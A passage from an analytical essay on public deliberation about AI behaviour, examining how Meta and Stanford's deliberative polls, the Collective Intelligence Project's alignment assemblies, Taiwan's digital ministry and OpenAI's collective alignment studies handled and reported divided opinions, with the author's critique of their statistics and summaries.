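Participants in Meta's forums rated a fixed list of proposals before and after a weekend of discussion, and for the 2023 forum Stanford's researchers published the shares in favour and against. The forums didn't have to produce a constitution, a policy or a slate, so no proposal had to be left out because participants were divided on it. One of Meta's criteria is that a topic should involve hard trade-offs or be likely to produce varying views.

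The format is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin, now director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed in the late 1980s. Meta had already used it in 2022, when more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse.

### How the deliberative poll worked

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give the participants information and time to discuss it, and then repeat the survey. A control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussion.

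The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels for the October 2023 forum on chatbots, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). About a third, 5,476 people, were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to the control group. Of those invited, 1,545 (39%) took part. The researchers weighted the answers so that each country's sample matched its population on age, gender and education.

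Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say that the results apply to the general population of each country, but their evidence for this is limited. Before the event, the participants' opinions differed little from the control group's in Brazil, Spain and the United States, but the two groups differed on 13 of 36 proposals in Germany. Everyone in both groups had said they were interested in joining online discussions, so the comparison can't show whether the participants thought like the two thirds of respondents who weren't interested.

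Participants received a 50-page information pack, according to Democracy Technologies, an outlet that attended by invitation. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research consultancy that worked with Meta on the forum, wrote the educational materials, and an advisory committee vetted them. Each proposal came with arguments for and against.

The forum had two sessions of about three hours each, on consecutive days. Participants met by video in groups of about ten, which software moderated. People joined a queue to speak for up to 45 seconds, and the software prompted those who stayed quiet. Each group then suggested questions for a panel of six experts, who answered some of them in a plenary session. After the weekend, participants filled in the questionnaire again.

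The software didn't always work well. Democracy Technologies saw groups sit in silence because many speakers didn't realise they could end their turn early. Some people kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts, but their answers still counted as opinions formed through discussion.

### Who chose the proposals

Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics with the Stanford team, and Meta chose the four countries. Participants could question the experts but couldn't add or reword proposals, whereas anyone in Anthropic's pilot who had cast enough votes could submit a statement.

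The 38 proposals covered a chatbot's sources, its use of personal data, its manner and its relationships with users. Most concerned features that a company could switch on or off. None distinguished children from adults, even though several dealt with romance or offensive content. Someone who would allow romantic chatbots for adults but not for teenagers had no proposal to support. Participants also raised job losses as a risk of AI, but no proposal addressed jobs. They also could not vote on whether Meta should have to follow the results.

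Canning Malkin, a founding member of the Global Citizens' Assembly Network, told Democracy Technologies that governments usually limit what such a process can cover before selecting participants. She said the choice of agenda raises the question of who ultimately has power. The same criticism applies to Meta, which had a commercial interest in the answers.

A fixed list helps measure disagreement because all participants rate the same wording twice, whereas Anthropic's participants each voted on about one statement in eight. With 336 to 414 people in each country, Meta's percentages have a margin of error of roughly five points, or somewhat more after weighting.

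### How the report coded the answers

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), with 5 meaning "in the middle". They could also answer "don't know". The tables give the average score and the shares of participants who opposed the proposal, chose the middle, favoured it or didn't know. Judging by the labels, scores of 0 to 4 count as opposition and 6 to 10 as support.

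Separating "in the middle" from "don't know" is an improvement on the "Pass / Unsure" button in Anthropic's pilot, which combined the two.

As with the ratings in Case Law for AI Policy, the average alone can hide a split. An average of 5 could mean that everyone chose 5, or that half chose 0 and half chose 10. In the first case, a company could adopt or drop the proposal without upsetting many people, but in the second, either decision would go against the strong views of half the participants.

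The averages near 5 in this forum mostly reflected a split between the two sides. After discussion, American participants averaged 4.91 on whether chatbots should be human-like, with 43.4% on the human-like side, 39.0% on the other side, 11.5% in the middle and 6.1% who didn't know. No proposal in any country had more than about a quarter of participants in the middle.

The average is still useful because it adds information that the percentages alone leave out. More Americans supported human-like chatbots than opposed them, yet the average score was below 5, so the opponents must have chosen scores further from the middle, on average, than the supporters did.

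Some of the report's demographic comparisons seem to confuse the share of participants in favour with the average score. Chang and colleagues write that support for human-like chatbots rose from 59.9% to 62.7% among Brazilian men and fell from 52.7% to 48.8% among women. If these were shares in favour, overall support after discussion would be about 56%, but the report's table puts it at 48.2%. The average score was 5.59, so the figures are probably average scores multiplied by ten. The final gap of "13.9%" would then be 1.4 points on the 0-to-10 scale. The gap between men and women did widen, but the report doesn't establish that the share in favour was 14 percentage points higher among men.

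Although no proposal needed a particular level of support, the report's text often treats 50% as a dividing line. One proposal would let all chatbots give replies that some people might find offensive, as long as users knew about it. It had 50.8% support in Spain, 50.7% in the United States and 49.7% in Brazil, with about a third opposed in each country. Chang and colleagues describe thin majorities in Spain and the United States and no majority in Brazil. The differences between the three results are within the margin of error, so the tables are more reliable here than the description.

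### The most divided proposals in 2023

The table shows four proposals that were closely contested before or after discussion. Each cell gives the percentage in favour, followed by the percentage opposed.

| Proposal, shortened | Brazil, before → after | Germany, before → after | Spain, before → after | United States, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be human-like | 48/29 → 48/34 | 42/37 → 40/45 | 38/41 → 54/33 | 39/39 → 43/39 |
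| Informed users may use chatbots in any way, including for romance | 38/44 → 38/46 | 26/50 → 37/51 | 30/48 → 37/47 | 37/47 → 37/43 |
| All chatbots may give offensive replies if users are informed | 56/26 → 50/32 | 41/37 → 42/38 | 48/28 → 51/34 | 45/34 → 51/32 |
| Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | 42/43 → 30/57 | 34/49 → 25/62 | 45/36 → 38/47 | 44/36 → 34/52 |

Discussion helped many people make up their minds about human-like chatbots but didn't bring them closer to agreement. Opinions shifted differently in each country. Support rose by 16 points in Spain, which became the only country with a majority in favour. German participants moved from slightly in favour to slightly against. In Brazil, the share who didn't know fell from 11.0% to 3.5%, while opposition grew by about five points and support barely changed.

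Much of the dispute was about whether users would know they were talking to a chatbot. Depending on the country, 52% to 63% of participants supported allowing human-like chatbots if users were informed, while 64% to 79% opposed allowing them even if users weren't informed. Three in ten Americans still opposed human-like chatbots when users would be informed.

On romance, all four countries ended with about 37% support. Support had risen by 11.5 points in Germany and 7 in Spain while opposition stayed almost unchanged, so the sides became more evenly matched. The rise in Germany is hard to interpret because participants there started out more opposed than the control group, averaging 3.77 against 4.83. The discussion may have persuaded them, or their first answers may have been unusually low by chance.

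BIT, which analysed a sample of the discussions, reports that participants in Spain and Brazil felt strongly against romantic relationships with chatbots. In the survey, though, support for such relationships was practically the same in all four countries and opposition was highest in Germany, so BIT's finding isn't good evidence of a difference between countries. People may have argued more forcefully in the Spanish and Brazilian conversations that BIT examined, but a product team shouldn't use that to estimate how many people object.

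The wording mattered here as well. At least 73% in every country, including 78% in Brazil, wanted chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship. Yet 64% of Brazilians also agreed that users should be able to interact with chatbots in any way they desired within the law, so at least 42% must have supported both proposals. They may not have thought of romance when they read "any way", or they may have seen no conflict between a default limit and a user's choice. A company could use these results to justify either limiting chatbots to friendly companionship or allowing any legal use.

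Brazilian and American participants moved in opposite directions on offensive replies, which brought the two countries closer together. In Brazil the average fell by about 0.65 points more than in the control group, who hadn't joined the discussion. The American change was not clearly different from the control group's. At least 65% in every country wanted chatbots to be inoffensive by default, and at least 69% wanted users to control how predictable chatbots were. An inoffensive default that users could change might therefore satisfy many people on both sides, although the proposal about user control didn't mention offensive content.

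Discussion considerably reduced the division over whether chatbots should use past conversations without telling anyone. Brazilian participants had been evenly split, while Spanish and American participants had leaned towards allowing this. By the end, opponents outnumbered supporters in all four countries, though the result was still fairly close in Spain. Between 78% and 88% supported the use of past conversations if users knew about it and could see and delete their history. A product team could act on this pair of results more easily than on any of the other three in the table.

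The countries differed most over whether a chatbot should use someone's online activity to personalise its replies. After discussion, 65% of Brazilians and 32% of Germans were in favour, almost the same as before. Support for doing this with the user's permission was higher, at 83% in Brazil and 58% in Germany. Chang and colleagues treat the forum as four separate deliberations, which keeps this difference visible. Averaging across all participants would have made support look moderate everywhere.

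Opinion within the United States also differed widely by age. Before discussion, participants aged 44 and under were much more favourable than older participants to romantic chatbots and to chatbots that help people with their relationships. The report gives gaps of 20 to 40 percentage points, which would be 2 to 4 points on the rating scale if these are also average scores multiplied by ten. Discussion narrowed these gaps only slightly.

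### How much discussion changed opinions

Chang and colleagues compared the change in participants' average ratings with the change in the control group's for 36 proposals in each of four countries, or 144 comparisons in all. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of them, while chance alone would produce about seven. The event clearly affected some opinions, but most average ratings did not change detectably more than the control group's.

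The researchers argue that unchanged opinions matter too, because people kept them after hearing the arguments against them. Deliberative polls are useful in this way. When a statement divides voters on Polis, an organiser can't tell whether better information would have resolved the dispute. If people are still divided after reading a briefing, discussing it and questioning experts, lack of information is a less likely explanation. But they could still change their minds after using the product, and six hours isn't long to cover 38 proposals.

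Meta's account emphasised agreement. Broxmeyer (2024), Meta's governance director, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that views had changed by as much as 20.5% on some questions, often towards consensus. But in Stanford's report, 20.5 points is the increase in the share of Germans who knew what a chatbot "hallucination" was. The largest change in a country's support for or opposition to a proposal was 16.1 points, in American opposition to using past conversations without telling the user.

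Broxmeyer's description of movement towards consensus fits that proposal, but not the German results on human-like chatbots or romance. Her list of findings includes majority support for human-like chatbots if people know what they are talking to. It doesn't mention that only Spain had a majority when the question left out this condition, and it doesn't cover romance or offensive replies. Readers could find those disagreements in Stanford's tables, but not in Meta's summary.

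### The 2024 forum on AI agents

The October 2024 forum was about AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Alongside the 887 participants from five countries, a control group of 1,033 people answered both surveys, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The researchers again treated each country as a separate deliberation. The number of proposals fell to 19, which gave participants more time for each.

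Stanford's research centre CDDRL, which houses the lab, describes the results in a short brief, CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Four of the subjects involved a choice between convenience and control:

- **Memory:** Participants preferred to choose actively whether an agent remembered their behaviour and preferences. Default memory, or a single request for permission, was less popular.
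- **Human-like behaviour:** They wanted to know when an agent was picking up on emotional cues and responding in a human-like way.
- **Independent action:** They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users couldn't see what the agents were doing.
- **Relationships with other people:** They were more willing to accept an agent's help if the other person knew about it.

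These preferences give a developer some direction, but they don't show how divided people were. The brief doesn't give the share opposed to each proposal or say whether discussion narrowed any splits. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, says participants were "in favor of" human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. That phrase could describe 52% support or 90%, and the difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to make the feature a default.

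The result also can't show that people had become more comfortable with human-like AI since 2023, because the two forums took place in different countries and covered different products. The 2024 summaries don't mention a proposal on romance with an AI, so there is no later result to compare with the 37% support in 2023.

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* omits the finding on human-like agents and describes the finding on memory differently from the Stanford announcement. The announcement says participants supported agents remembering conversations "especially if" users had transparency and control, while Meta's page says they supported it "as long as" those protections were in place. Under the first wording, people might prefer the protections but accept memory without them, whereas the second makes the protections a condition of their support. A product team would need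 the percentages for each version of the proposal to know which description is more accurate.

In November 2025, Meta and Stanford ran another forum on agents with companies including Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for high-risk medical or financial tasks, but more open to agents acting independently if the user gave final approval. This summary doesn't report how large the dissenting groups were either.

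### How participants rated the forums

Participants in all four countries rated the 2023 event at least 8 out of 10 on average, and the small group discussions above 8. Brazilians were the most positive overall. CDDRL reports high ratings in 2024 too, and says participants felt the forum had exposed them to other perspectives.

These are good results for a long online event, but they come only from people who chose to attend. They also don't measure whether participants would accept a decision that went against them. As in Anthropic's pilot, participants gave feedback before seeing any outcome, so supporters and opponents of romantic chatbots could both enjoy the conversation and still hope to get their way.

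Democracy Technologies found that most of the participants it observed were enthusiastic, but some were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen with the results. Meta had not committed in advance to any particular action. Kris Rose, its head of governance insights, accepted that it was fair to ask whether a company would use what it heard.

After the 2024 forum, Stanford's lab said it would hold calls with participants from every past forum to explain the findings and Meta's response. Meta also promised to disclose more about how it used the results and to support independent researchers evaluating the forums' data. The calls are a sensible improvement, especially if participants can say whether they accept the response and the organisers publish those answers.

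### Whether the forum made people more favourable to AI

After the 2023 forum, more people in every country thought that AI had a positive impact:

| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 points |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 points |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 points |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 points |

The share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose, by between 7 and 12 points. Critics could use these figures to argue that a company with AI products to promote had paid for an event that made people like AI more. CDDRL reports that positive views of AI and interest in it also rose substantially in several countries in 2024.

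Stanford's researchers attribute the change to learning. Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, says in the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* that the shift "underscores the value of informed discussion" and was especially notable among people previously unfamiliar with AI. Fishkin notes that panels of competing experts answered participants' questions. Broxmeyer similarly argues that the changes in opinion reflect a better understanding of the proposals and their trade-offs.

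Participants' share of correct answers rose in 19 of 20 comparisons, covering five factual questions in four countries. But people can become better informed and still be influenced by which facts the organisers chose to include. Siu's reply explains how the shift could be legitimate, but it doesn't rule out a slant in the materials.

The other survey answers make it less likely that the forum simply persuaded participants to favor chatbots. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose from 52.6% to 63.9% in Spain and from 57.3% to 69.0% in the United States. German participants became more worried about privacy. But participants in all four countries became less likely to think that chatbots would make students lose their ability to think critically, and Brazilian participants became less worried about fake news.

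Participants left with a better opinion of AI in general, but they became more opposed to two practices that a company might find convenient: human-like chatbots that don't inform the user, and the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge. This makes the results on particular proposals more credible than if every answer had moved in the industry's favour.

The control group can't settle the matter, because Chang and colleagues don't give a control comparison for the question about AI's overall impact. Even if they did, the control group received no briefing materials, so nobody could separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reading the organisers' 50 pages. At the next forum, Stanford could give a third group the materials without the discussion, and a fourth group a briefing written by critics of the industry. If opinions of AI rose only among people who had read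 the standard briefing, the criticism would be right.

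## What alignment assemblies did with divided statements

CIP and Taiwan's digital ministry changed tools from one alignment assembly to the next, whereas Meta used the same format for each of its forums on AI. Depending on the tool, a divided statement might end up in the middle of a ranking, become a workshop topic, or appear as a percentage in a survey report.

The first assembly, linked to the 2023 Summit for Democracy, used Polis. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says in a Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript that the analysis showed more consensus than disagreement, despite sharp polarization. But that comparison depends on which statements people wrote. If ten participants each submit a differently worded statement that AI should be safe, the analysis counts ten statements with consensus, while a bitter dispute over one statement counts as a single disagreement.

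### How pairwise ranking treats a divided statement

For the next assembly, in June 2023, CIP switched to All Our Ideas, a website where people see two statements and choose the one they prefer. In a transcript from PDIS, a digital team in Taiwan's government, Tang describes it as a tool for prioritizing competing values, such as honesty and harmlessness.

In *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) reports that 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, took part over two weeks. They compared statements about what they wanted to ensure "when it comes to making AI safe for the public" and could add their own. After moderation there were 136 statements, with 92 seed statements from CIP and 44 from participants. OpenAI joined as a "committed audience", agreeing to attend a roundtable and respond to the report.

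On All Our Ideas, people have to choose between statements, so a vote for one is always a vote against another, whereas on Polis they can agree with every statement they see. CIP ranked the statements by a "Priority Score" based on each one's wins and losses. Because CIP set no threshold, a contested statement could move down the list but stayed on it.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people compare every pair of four statements. Half rank a government licence for AI developers first and half rank it last, but they all rank the other three in the same order. The table shows how the statements would do if the same people also voted on them one at a time and Polis placed the two halves in different opinion groups.

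| Statement | Agree, voting singly | Group-aware consensus | Share of votes won in pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit when it is unsure | 100% | 1 | 83% |
| The AI should protect users' data | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Developers should need a government licence | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| The AI should be polite | 100% | 1 | 17% |

The licence wins 50 of the 100 votes in each of its three pairings, or 150 of 300. Data protection also wins 150: all 100 against politeness, 50 against the licence and none against admitting uncertainty. The ranking therefore places the two level, while a filter like Anthropic's would drop the licence and keep the other three statements. If 60 people supported the licence instead of 50, it would overtake data protection in the ranking, with 60% of its votes to data protection's 47%.

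Keeping a contested statement on the list is useful, but its score doesn't show that it is contested. The licence and data protection both score 50%, although half the participants rejected the licence and nobody rejected data protection. Politeness comes last although everyone wants it. An organiser would need each person's choices, not just the totals, to distinguish a statement that divides people from one they all consider moderately important.

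### What ranked low in the assembly with OpenAI

The scores ran from 67 down to 20. These five statements, mostly shortened here, came last:

- "Get rid of regulations and disclaimers on just let it run wild" (20)
- AI should have the same freedom of speech as people (33)
- AI is dangerous and needs the kind of regulation that applies to nuclear weapons (35)
- The language model repeats what its user will agree with (37)
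- People do not get too attached to chatbots as romantic partners or friends (37)

CIP's first finding was that people want regulation and "categorically reject" a Wild West. As evidence, it cites the two lowest-ranked statements and the second-highest, which called for "sufficient regulations". Participants ranked both extremes on regulation near the bottom, but the finding mentions only the Wild West, and the comparison with nuclear weapons appears only in an appendix. People who want very different amounts of regulation could also choose the same statement in favor of "sufficient" regulations.

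The other low scores are harder to interpret. The statement about repeating what users will agree with is probably missing a "not". If participants saw the same error, they were rejecting flattery rather than rating it a minor concern. The low score for romantic attachment doesn't mean people approved of it either. In Meta's forum four months later, large majorities wanted chatbots to stick to friendly companionship. People could hold that view and still think misuse or poor oversight mattered more.

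Small differences in wording, or chance, seem to have greatly affected how statements ranked. A statement about not using AI to spread misinformation ranked 8th, while one about not using it for disinformation ranked 35th. I would be wary of reading much into the middle rankings.

CIP also grouped the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. "Non-Interference", the category for worries about heavy-handed rules, had the lowest average by a wide margin, but it contained only three statements, compared with 32 on governance. If one of the three was the "run wild" statement, as seems likely, its score of 20 would have pulled the average down sharply. People who feared excessive regulation but didn't want to abolish regulation had few statements to choose from.

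The ranking excluded nothing, so only moderation could remove a view completely. CIP's moderation criteria were much the same as in the Anthropic pilot. They ruled out statements CIP couldn't act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. OpenAI was unlikely to act on that statement, but the ranking could still have measured how many people preferred it to milder proposals.

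Readers can recover only part of what the report leaves out. CIP links to spreadsheets that it says list the seed statements and assign concerns to categories. Even a complete list of scores wouldn't identify the divided statements, for the same reason as in the example above. Readers would need the individual choices, with a code linking those made by the same person.

Six participants later met OpenAI at the roundtable. CIP had contacted the first few people who expressed interest and checked that they were serious and available, so it didn't select them to represent opposing views. They talked about overreliance on AI, the subject of the top-ranked statement. One compared ChatGPT with satellite navigation, which had stopped people memorising routes, and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another wished the public had access to the explanation he had just heard of how chatbots work.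 The discussion gave OpenAI a fuller account of a shared concern, but OpenAI would have learned more about the disagreement from a roundtable on one of the contested statements.

Citizens Foundation, the Icelandic organisation behind All Our Ideas, points out that participants wrote all of the top five statements, and concludes that the public had expanded an expert agenda. That is a fair point in favour of open submissions, although the foundation has an interest in the tool's success. The winning statements also had an advantage because they were broad, so more people had a reason to choose them than to choose a seed about a single risk. One was that AI should help people and not hurt them, and another combined fact-checking, hate speech, planned violence and harmful questions.

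### How Taiwan turned divided statements into workshop topics

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs became a CIP partner in May 2023. The ministry's stated goal, on its overview page *Alignment Assemblies*, is to help Taiwan reach a public consensus on AI's risks and on what people need from AI. In its first assembly, though, the ministry used disagreement to decide what people should discuss next.

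The process began with a Polis vote on generative AI. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements by 1 August 2023. Polis sorted 260 of the voters into three opinion groups. The other 143 had probably cast too few votes to be placed.

The organisers, a team at National Chengchi University, published three lists: statements with high overall agreement, statements on which all the groups agreed, and ten "divergent" statements. They gave no threshold for any list. On the first list, labelling the sources that AI-generated content refers to had the highest agreement, at 95%. The table shows six of the divergent statements, with the share of passes calculated from the other two figures.

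| Statement, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government use of AI is trustworthy | 36% | 35% | 29% |
| AI will lead to a "no-truth" era | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| People exaggerate the fear of new technology | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| AI makes it harder to obtain accurate data | 45% | 27% | 28% |
| There should be a separate award for AI works | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| Teachers must offer more authentic experiences than AI content | 63% | 13% | 24% |

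The first two statements were clearly contested. On the last two, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than four to one, and passes were more common than disagreement. The organisers had therefore listed divided and unsettled statements together. The percentages also combine the three opinion groups, so they don't show whether the groups disagreed with one another or were split internally.

The English page is misleading on two of the ten statements. It gives disagreement on trusting the government's use of AI as 5%, which would mean that most people had passed. A Chinese draft, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, gives 35%, the figure in the table. The English page also reports 60% agreement that something becomes more meaningful when AI makes it, whereas the Chinese draft reports 60% agreement that things made by humans are more meaningful. The draft links to the public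 Polis report, which contains the original statements and votes.

The organisers noted that the votes couldn't show why people disagreed, so they took the disputed subjects to workshops in Taipei and Tainan. A total of 95 people attended. Most had entered the ministry's annual ideas competition, the Ideathon, and the rest were invited experts. More than 60% worked in digital technology or design. Each workshop had six tables, with topics that included the government's own use of AI, regulation, intellectual property and education.

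This was more constructive than leaving the statements out, but some of the disagreement was lost when the organisers turned statements into topics. The table on government had questions about how AI would affect public services, office work and the training of civil servants. None was about whether people trusted the government to use AI, the question that had split the online voters almost equally.

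The organisers also acknowledged that assigning volunteers to tables at random left some people discussing subjects they knew little about. They recommended covering a single topic, occupation or industry next time. They also warned that participants rarely have the energy to follow what happens to their recommendations.

### What happened to the proposal for a separate AI award

The proposal for a separate AI award is the easiest to trace because it concerned the ministry's own competition, the Ideathon. According to the Chinese draft, one purpose of the workshops was to help revise the Ideathon's entry rules in response to generative AI. The Collective Intelligence Project also wrote in *Alignment Assemblies* that the results would "directly structure the Ideathon".

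Online, 66% of voters supported a separate award and 15% opposed it. The ministry lists 48 voters for this statement, but 48 voters can't produce 66%, because 31 votes would round to 65% and 32 to 67%. The true number may have been 148, which fits both 66% and 15%.

The workshops opened with a short play about a similar dispute. An office worker with ten hours left before a competition deadline uses AI to make his images. A reviewer notices, finds that part of the work comes from other people who aren't credited, and asks the organisers to disqualify the office worker.

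In Taipei, most tables saw no need for competitions to have separate AI and non-AI categories, as long as entrants recorded how they had made the work or how much AI they had used. A few tables did want separate categories. Participants in the Tainan workshop favoured categories based on the share of AI in a work, though they thought the answer depended on whether the competition was judging technical skill, human qualities or a balance of the two. They also pointed out that categories would be meaningless if nobody could detect AI use.

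The rules for the next competition, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第三屆點子松徵件辦法* (2024), provide one set of prizes for everyone, with no AI category, and don't require entrants to disclose AI use. Entries must be original and not infringe anyone's rights, which covers part of the reviewer's complaint in the play.

The result matches the Taipei majority's view on categories but leaves out the disclosure they wanted, and it goes against two thirds of the online voters. The ministry may have had good reasons. The 2024 theme was how humans and AI would live together in 2040, so treating the use of AI as a special case might have seemed odd. But in the rules the ministry didn't explain its decision or mention the workshops, so an entrant who had voted for a separate award couldn't learn from the rules why there wasn't one.

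### Taiwan's deliberative poll of 2024

The ministry's next assembly, on 23 March 2024, was an online deliberative poll about how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", broadly the reliability of information online. National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University ran it on Stanford's discussion platform. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that the government sent 200,000 text messages at random and received 1,760 valid responses. In the end, 447 people attended.

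The survey analysis covers 436 participants, who rated proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion. As in Meta's forums, scores of 6 to 10 counted as support, and no proposal had to reach a threshold. The organisers weighted the sample by age, gender and region. About 88% of participants had at least a college education, so the results are much less informative about people without one.

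By the end, the most contested proposal was that platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data. Support for it fell from 83.1% to 55.6%, while no other reported proposal lost as much as ten points. Some participants may have heard that disclosure would help people who spread false information to avoid detection, but the ministry doesn't explain the change. It coded neutral and opposing answers separately but published only the share in support, so readers can't tell how many of the other 44.4% opposed disclosure and how many were neutral.

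The poll also failed to settle its first question, whether to rely on self-regulation by platforms or strengthen government supervision. After discussion, 85.3% said platforms should have primary responsibility for information integrity and 86.2% said the government should, so at least 71.5% must have supported both. People may have wanted shared responsibility, but only one party can be primarily responsible. A pairwise question would have made them choose between the two. The ministry's summary of the survey mentions the 85% who favoured platform responsibility but not the slightly larger share who favoured government responsibility.

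Officials followed up on proposals with broad support. On 17 April the ministry met international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting language models to its AI evaluation centre. About 88% of participants had wanted the centre to test models for information integrity. The ministry also linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would require advertisements to disclose deepfakes. Nearly 90% had supported requiring users to label AI-generated content. The ministry didn't mention algorithm disclosure in its account of these follow-ups.

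Participants rated the event 8.0 out of 10 on average. They gave 7.56 for whether the platform had ensured that opposing views were considered, and 7.01 for the group discussions. These scores are favourable, but they would be more informative if the ministry had reported separately how people on the losing side of the closest proposals rated the event.

### The Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are recurring international surveys with a discussion component. *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. The questions in the 2025 index covered how people use AI, how much they trust it and how they expect it to affect their lives.

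Participants join through the recruitment site Prolific and spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*. As in the Collective Dialogues sessions, the agreement figures for written answers are partly Remesh's estimates.

The summary gives percentages, including some for clear minorities, without sorting answers into consensus and disagreement. It reports that 17% considered AI romantic partners acceptable and 11% would personally consider such a relationship. On jobs, 28% thought AI would make good ones more available and 55% thought less available. Reporting both sides is more useful, because the 17% figure alone doesn't show whether opposition was overwhelming or many people had no firm view.

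Some headings make a divided result sound settled. The heading "People trust AI more than their governments" refers to the 58% who trusted chatbots more than elected representatives. In the section on children, CIP writes that the public draws "a sharp protective line", and 73.1% supported actively discouraging children's attachment to AI. But CIP also reports that parents were less strict about children's use of AI than other people were. A developer choosing default settings for families would want the results for parents shown separately.

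The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) publishes the full dataset so readers can look for such differences themselves, and it invited outsiders to do so through its *Global Dialogues Challenge*. One entry, *Beyond the Hype*, argues that cataloguing opinions isn't enough and relates them to countries' prosperity, digital readiness and trust in institutions. It doesn't evaluate how well CIP collected the data.

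Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, describes a use that depends on disagreement. CIP is developing tests of whether language models can predict how particular demographic groups would answer. A model that gave the majority's answer for every group would do badly, even if it described the overall consensus correctly.

The size of each round limits how finely anyone can divide the data. For one set of findings, the Collective Intelligence Project told a reader that it had surveyed 1,000 people from around 70 countries. That sample is large enough to describe a worldwide split, but it averages about 14 people per country, far too few to say which countries are on each side.

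## What the companies did with contested results afterwards

After the pilots reported their results, each company decided for itself what to do about the questions they left open. Participants disagreed with one another on some of these questions, such as human-like chatbots in Meta's 2023 forum. On others, most participants wanted something the company did not allow. The few later changes to AI rules that outsiders can trace all came from points on which participants largely agreed and the company had no objection.

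### OpenAI's Collective Alignment team

OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team in January 2024 to succeed its grant programme. The team's researchers and engineers were to build a system for collecting public input and "encoding" it into OpenAI's products, according to the news site OODA Loop.

Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, described its plans that April in a talk, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). He said the team was working several of the grant prototypes into OpenAI's development process and asking product teams what they wanted to learn from the public. His democratic reason for sharing control was that he didn't think any small group could be trusted to always choose well for everyone else. He also gave commercial reasons, saying that models suited to local values would sell better and that models behaving as people wanted would give legislators less cause for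 severe action. These reasons can lead to different treatments of disagreement, because a company can sell in more countries by offering each its own version, but sharing power requires it to accept some decisions it dislikes.

A year later OpenAI updated the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Early insights "directly informed some modifications", but OpenAI didn't say which ones, so outsiders can't tell whether the studies settled a dispute or fixed a confusing sentence.

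### Comparing people's rankings with the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) gives a much fuller account of a larger exercise. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English.

Participants judged answers to invented user requests rather than reading the Model Spec itself. The researchers had based the requests on principles in the Spec that people might reasonably dispute. Hitzig and colleagues, who later worked with the same data, list those principles, which include the rules against erotica and gore and against the targeted manipulation of political views, so OpenAI had deliberately sought disagreement on both subjects. One sample request, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini, with explicit language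 allowed.

For each request, participants saw four possible answers. A model wrote three of them to reflect different opinions about how best to reply, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the four and explained their choices. They also rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* lists 18,384 assessments of 1,078 requests by 1,012 people, or about 18 assessments per person and 17 per request.

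OpenAI then gave the Spec to a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, and had it rank the same four answers. Differences between people's rankings and the ranker's pointed to possible disagreements between the public and the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

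The comparison depends heavily on the ranker. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings might therefore match participants' because of that training, even where the Spec supported the opposite ranking. OpenAI could test this by reversing a few rules in the Spec and checking whether the ranker's agreement with participants falls.

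### What 80% agreement can mean

An agreement rate of 80% could mean either that the public is divided or that it disagrees with the company. The table shows two invented cases. Agreement is counted for each pair of answers, so ordering the answers at random would give a rate of 50%.

| How participants ranked each pair | How the Spec ranked it | Agreement | Highest agreement any Spec could reach |
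|---|---|---|---|
| 80% one way, 20% the other | With the majority every time | 80% | 80% |
| Everyone the same way | Against them on one pair in five | 80% | 100% |

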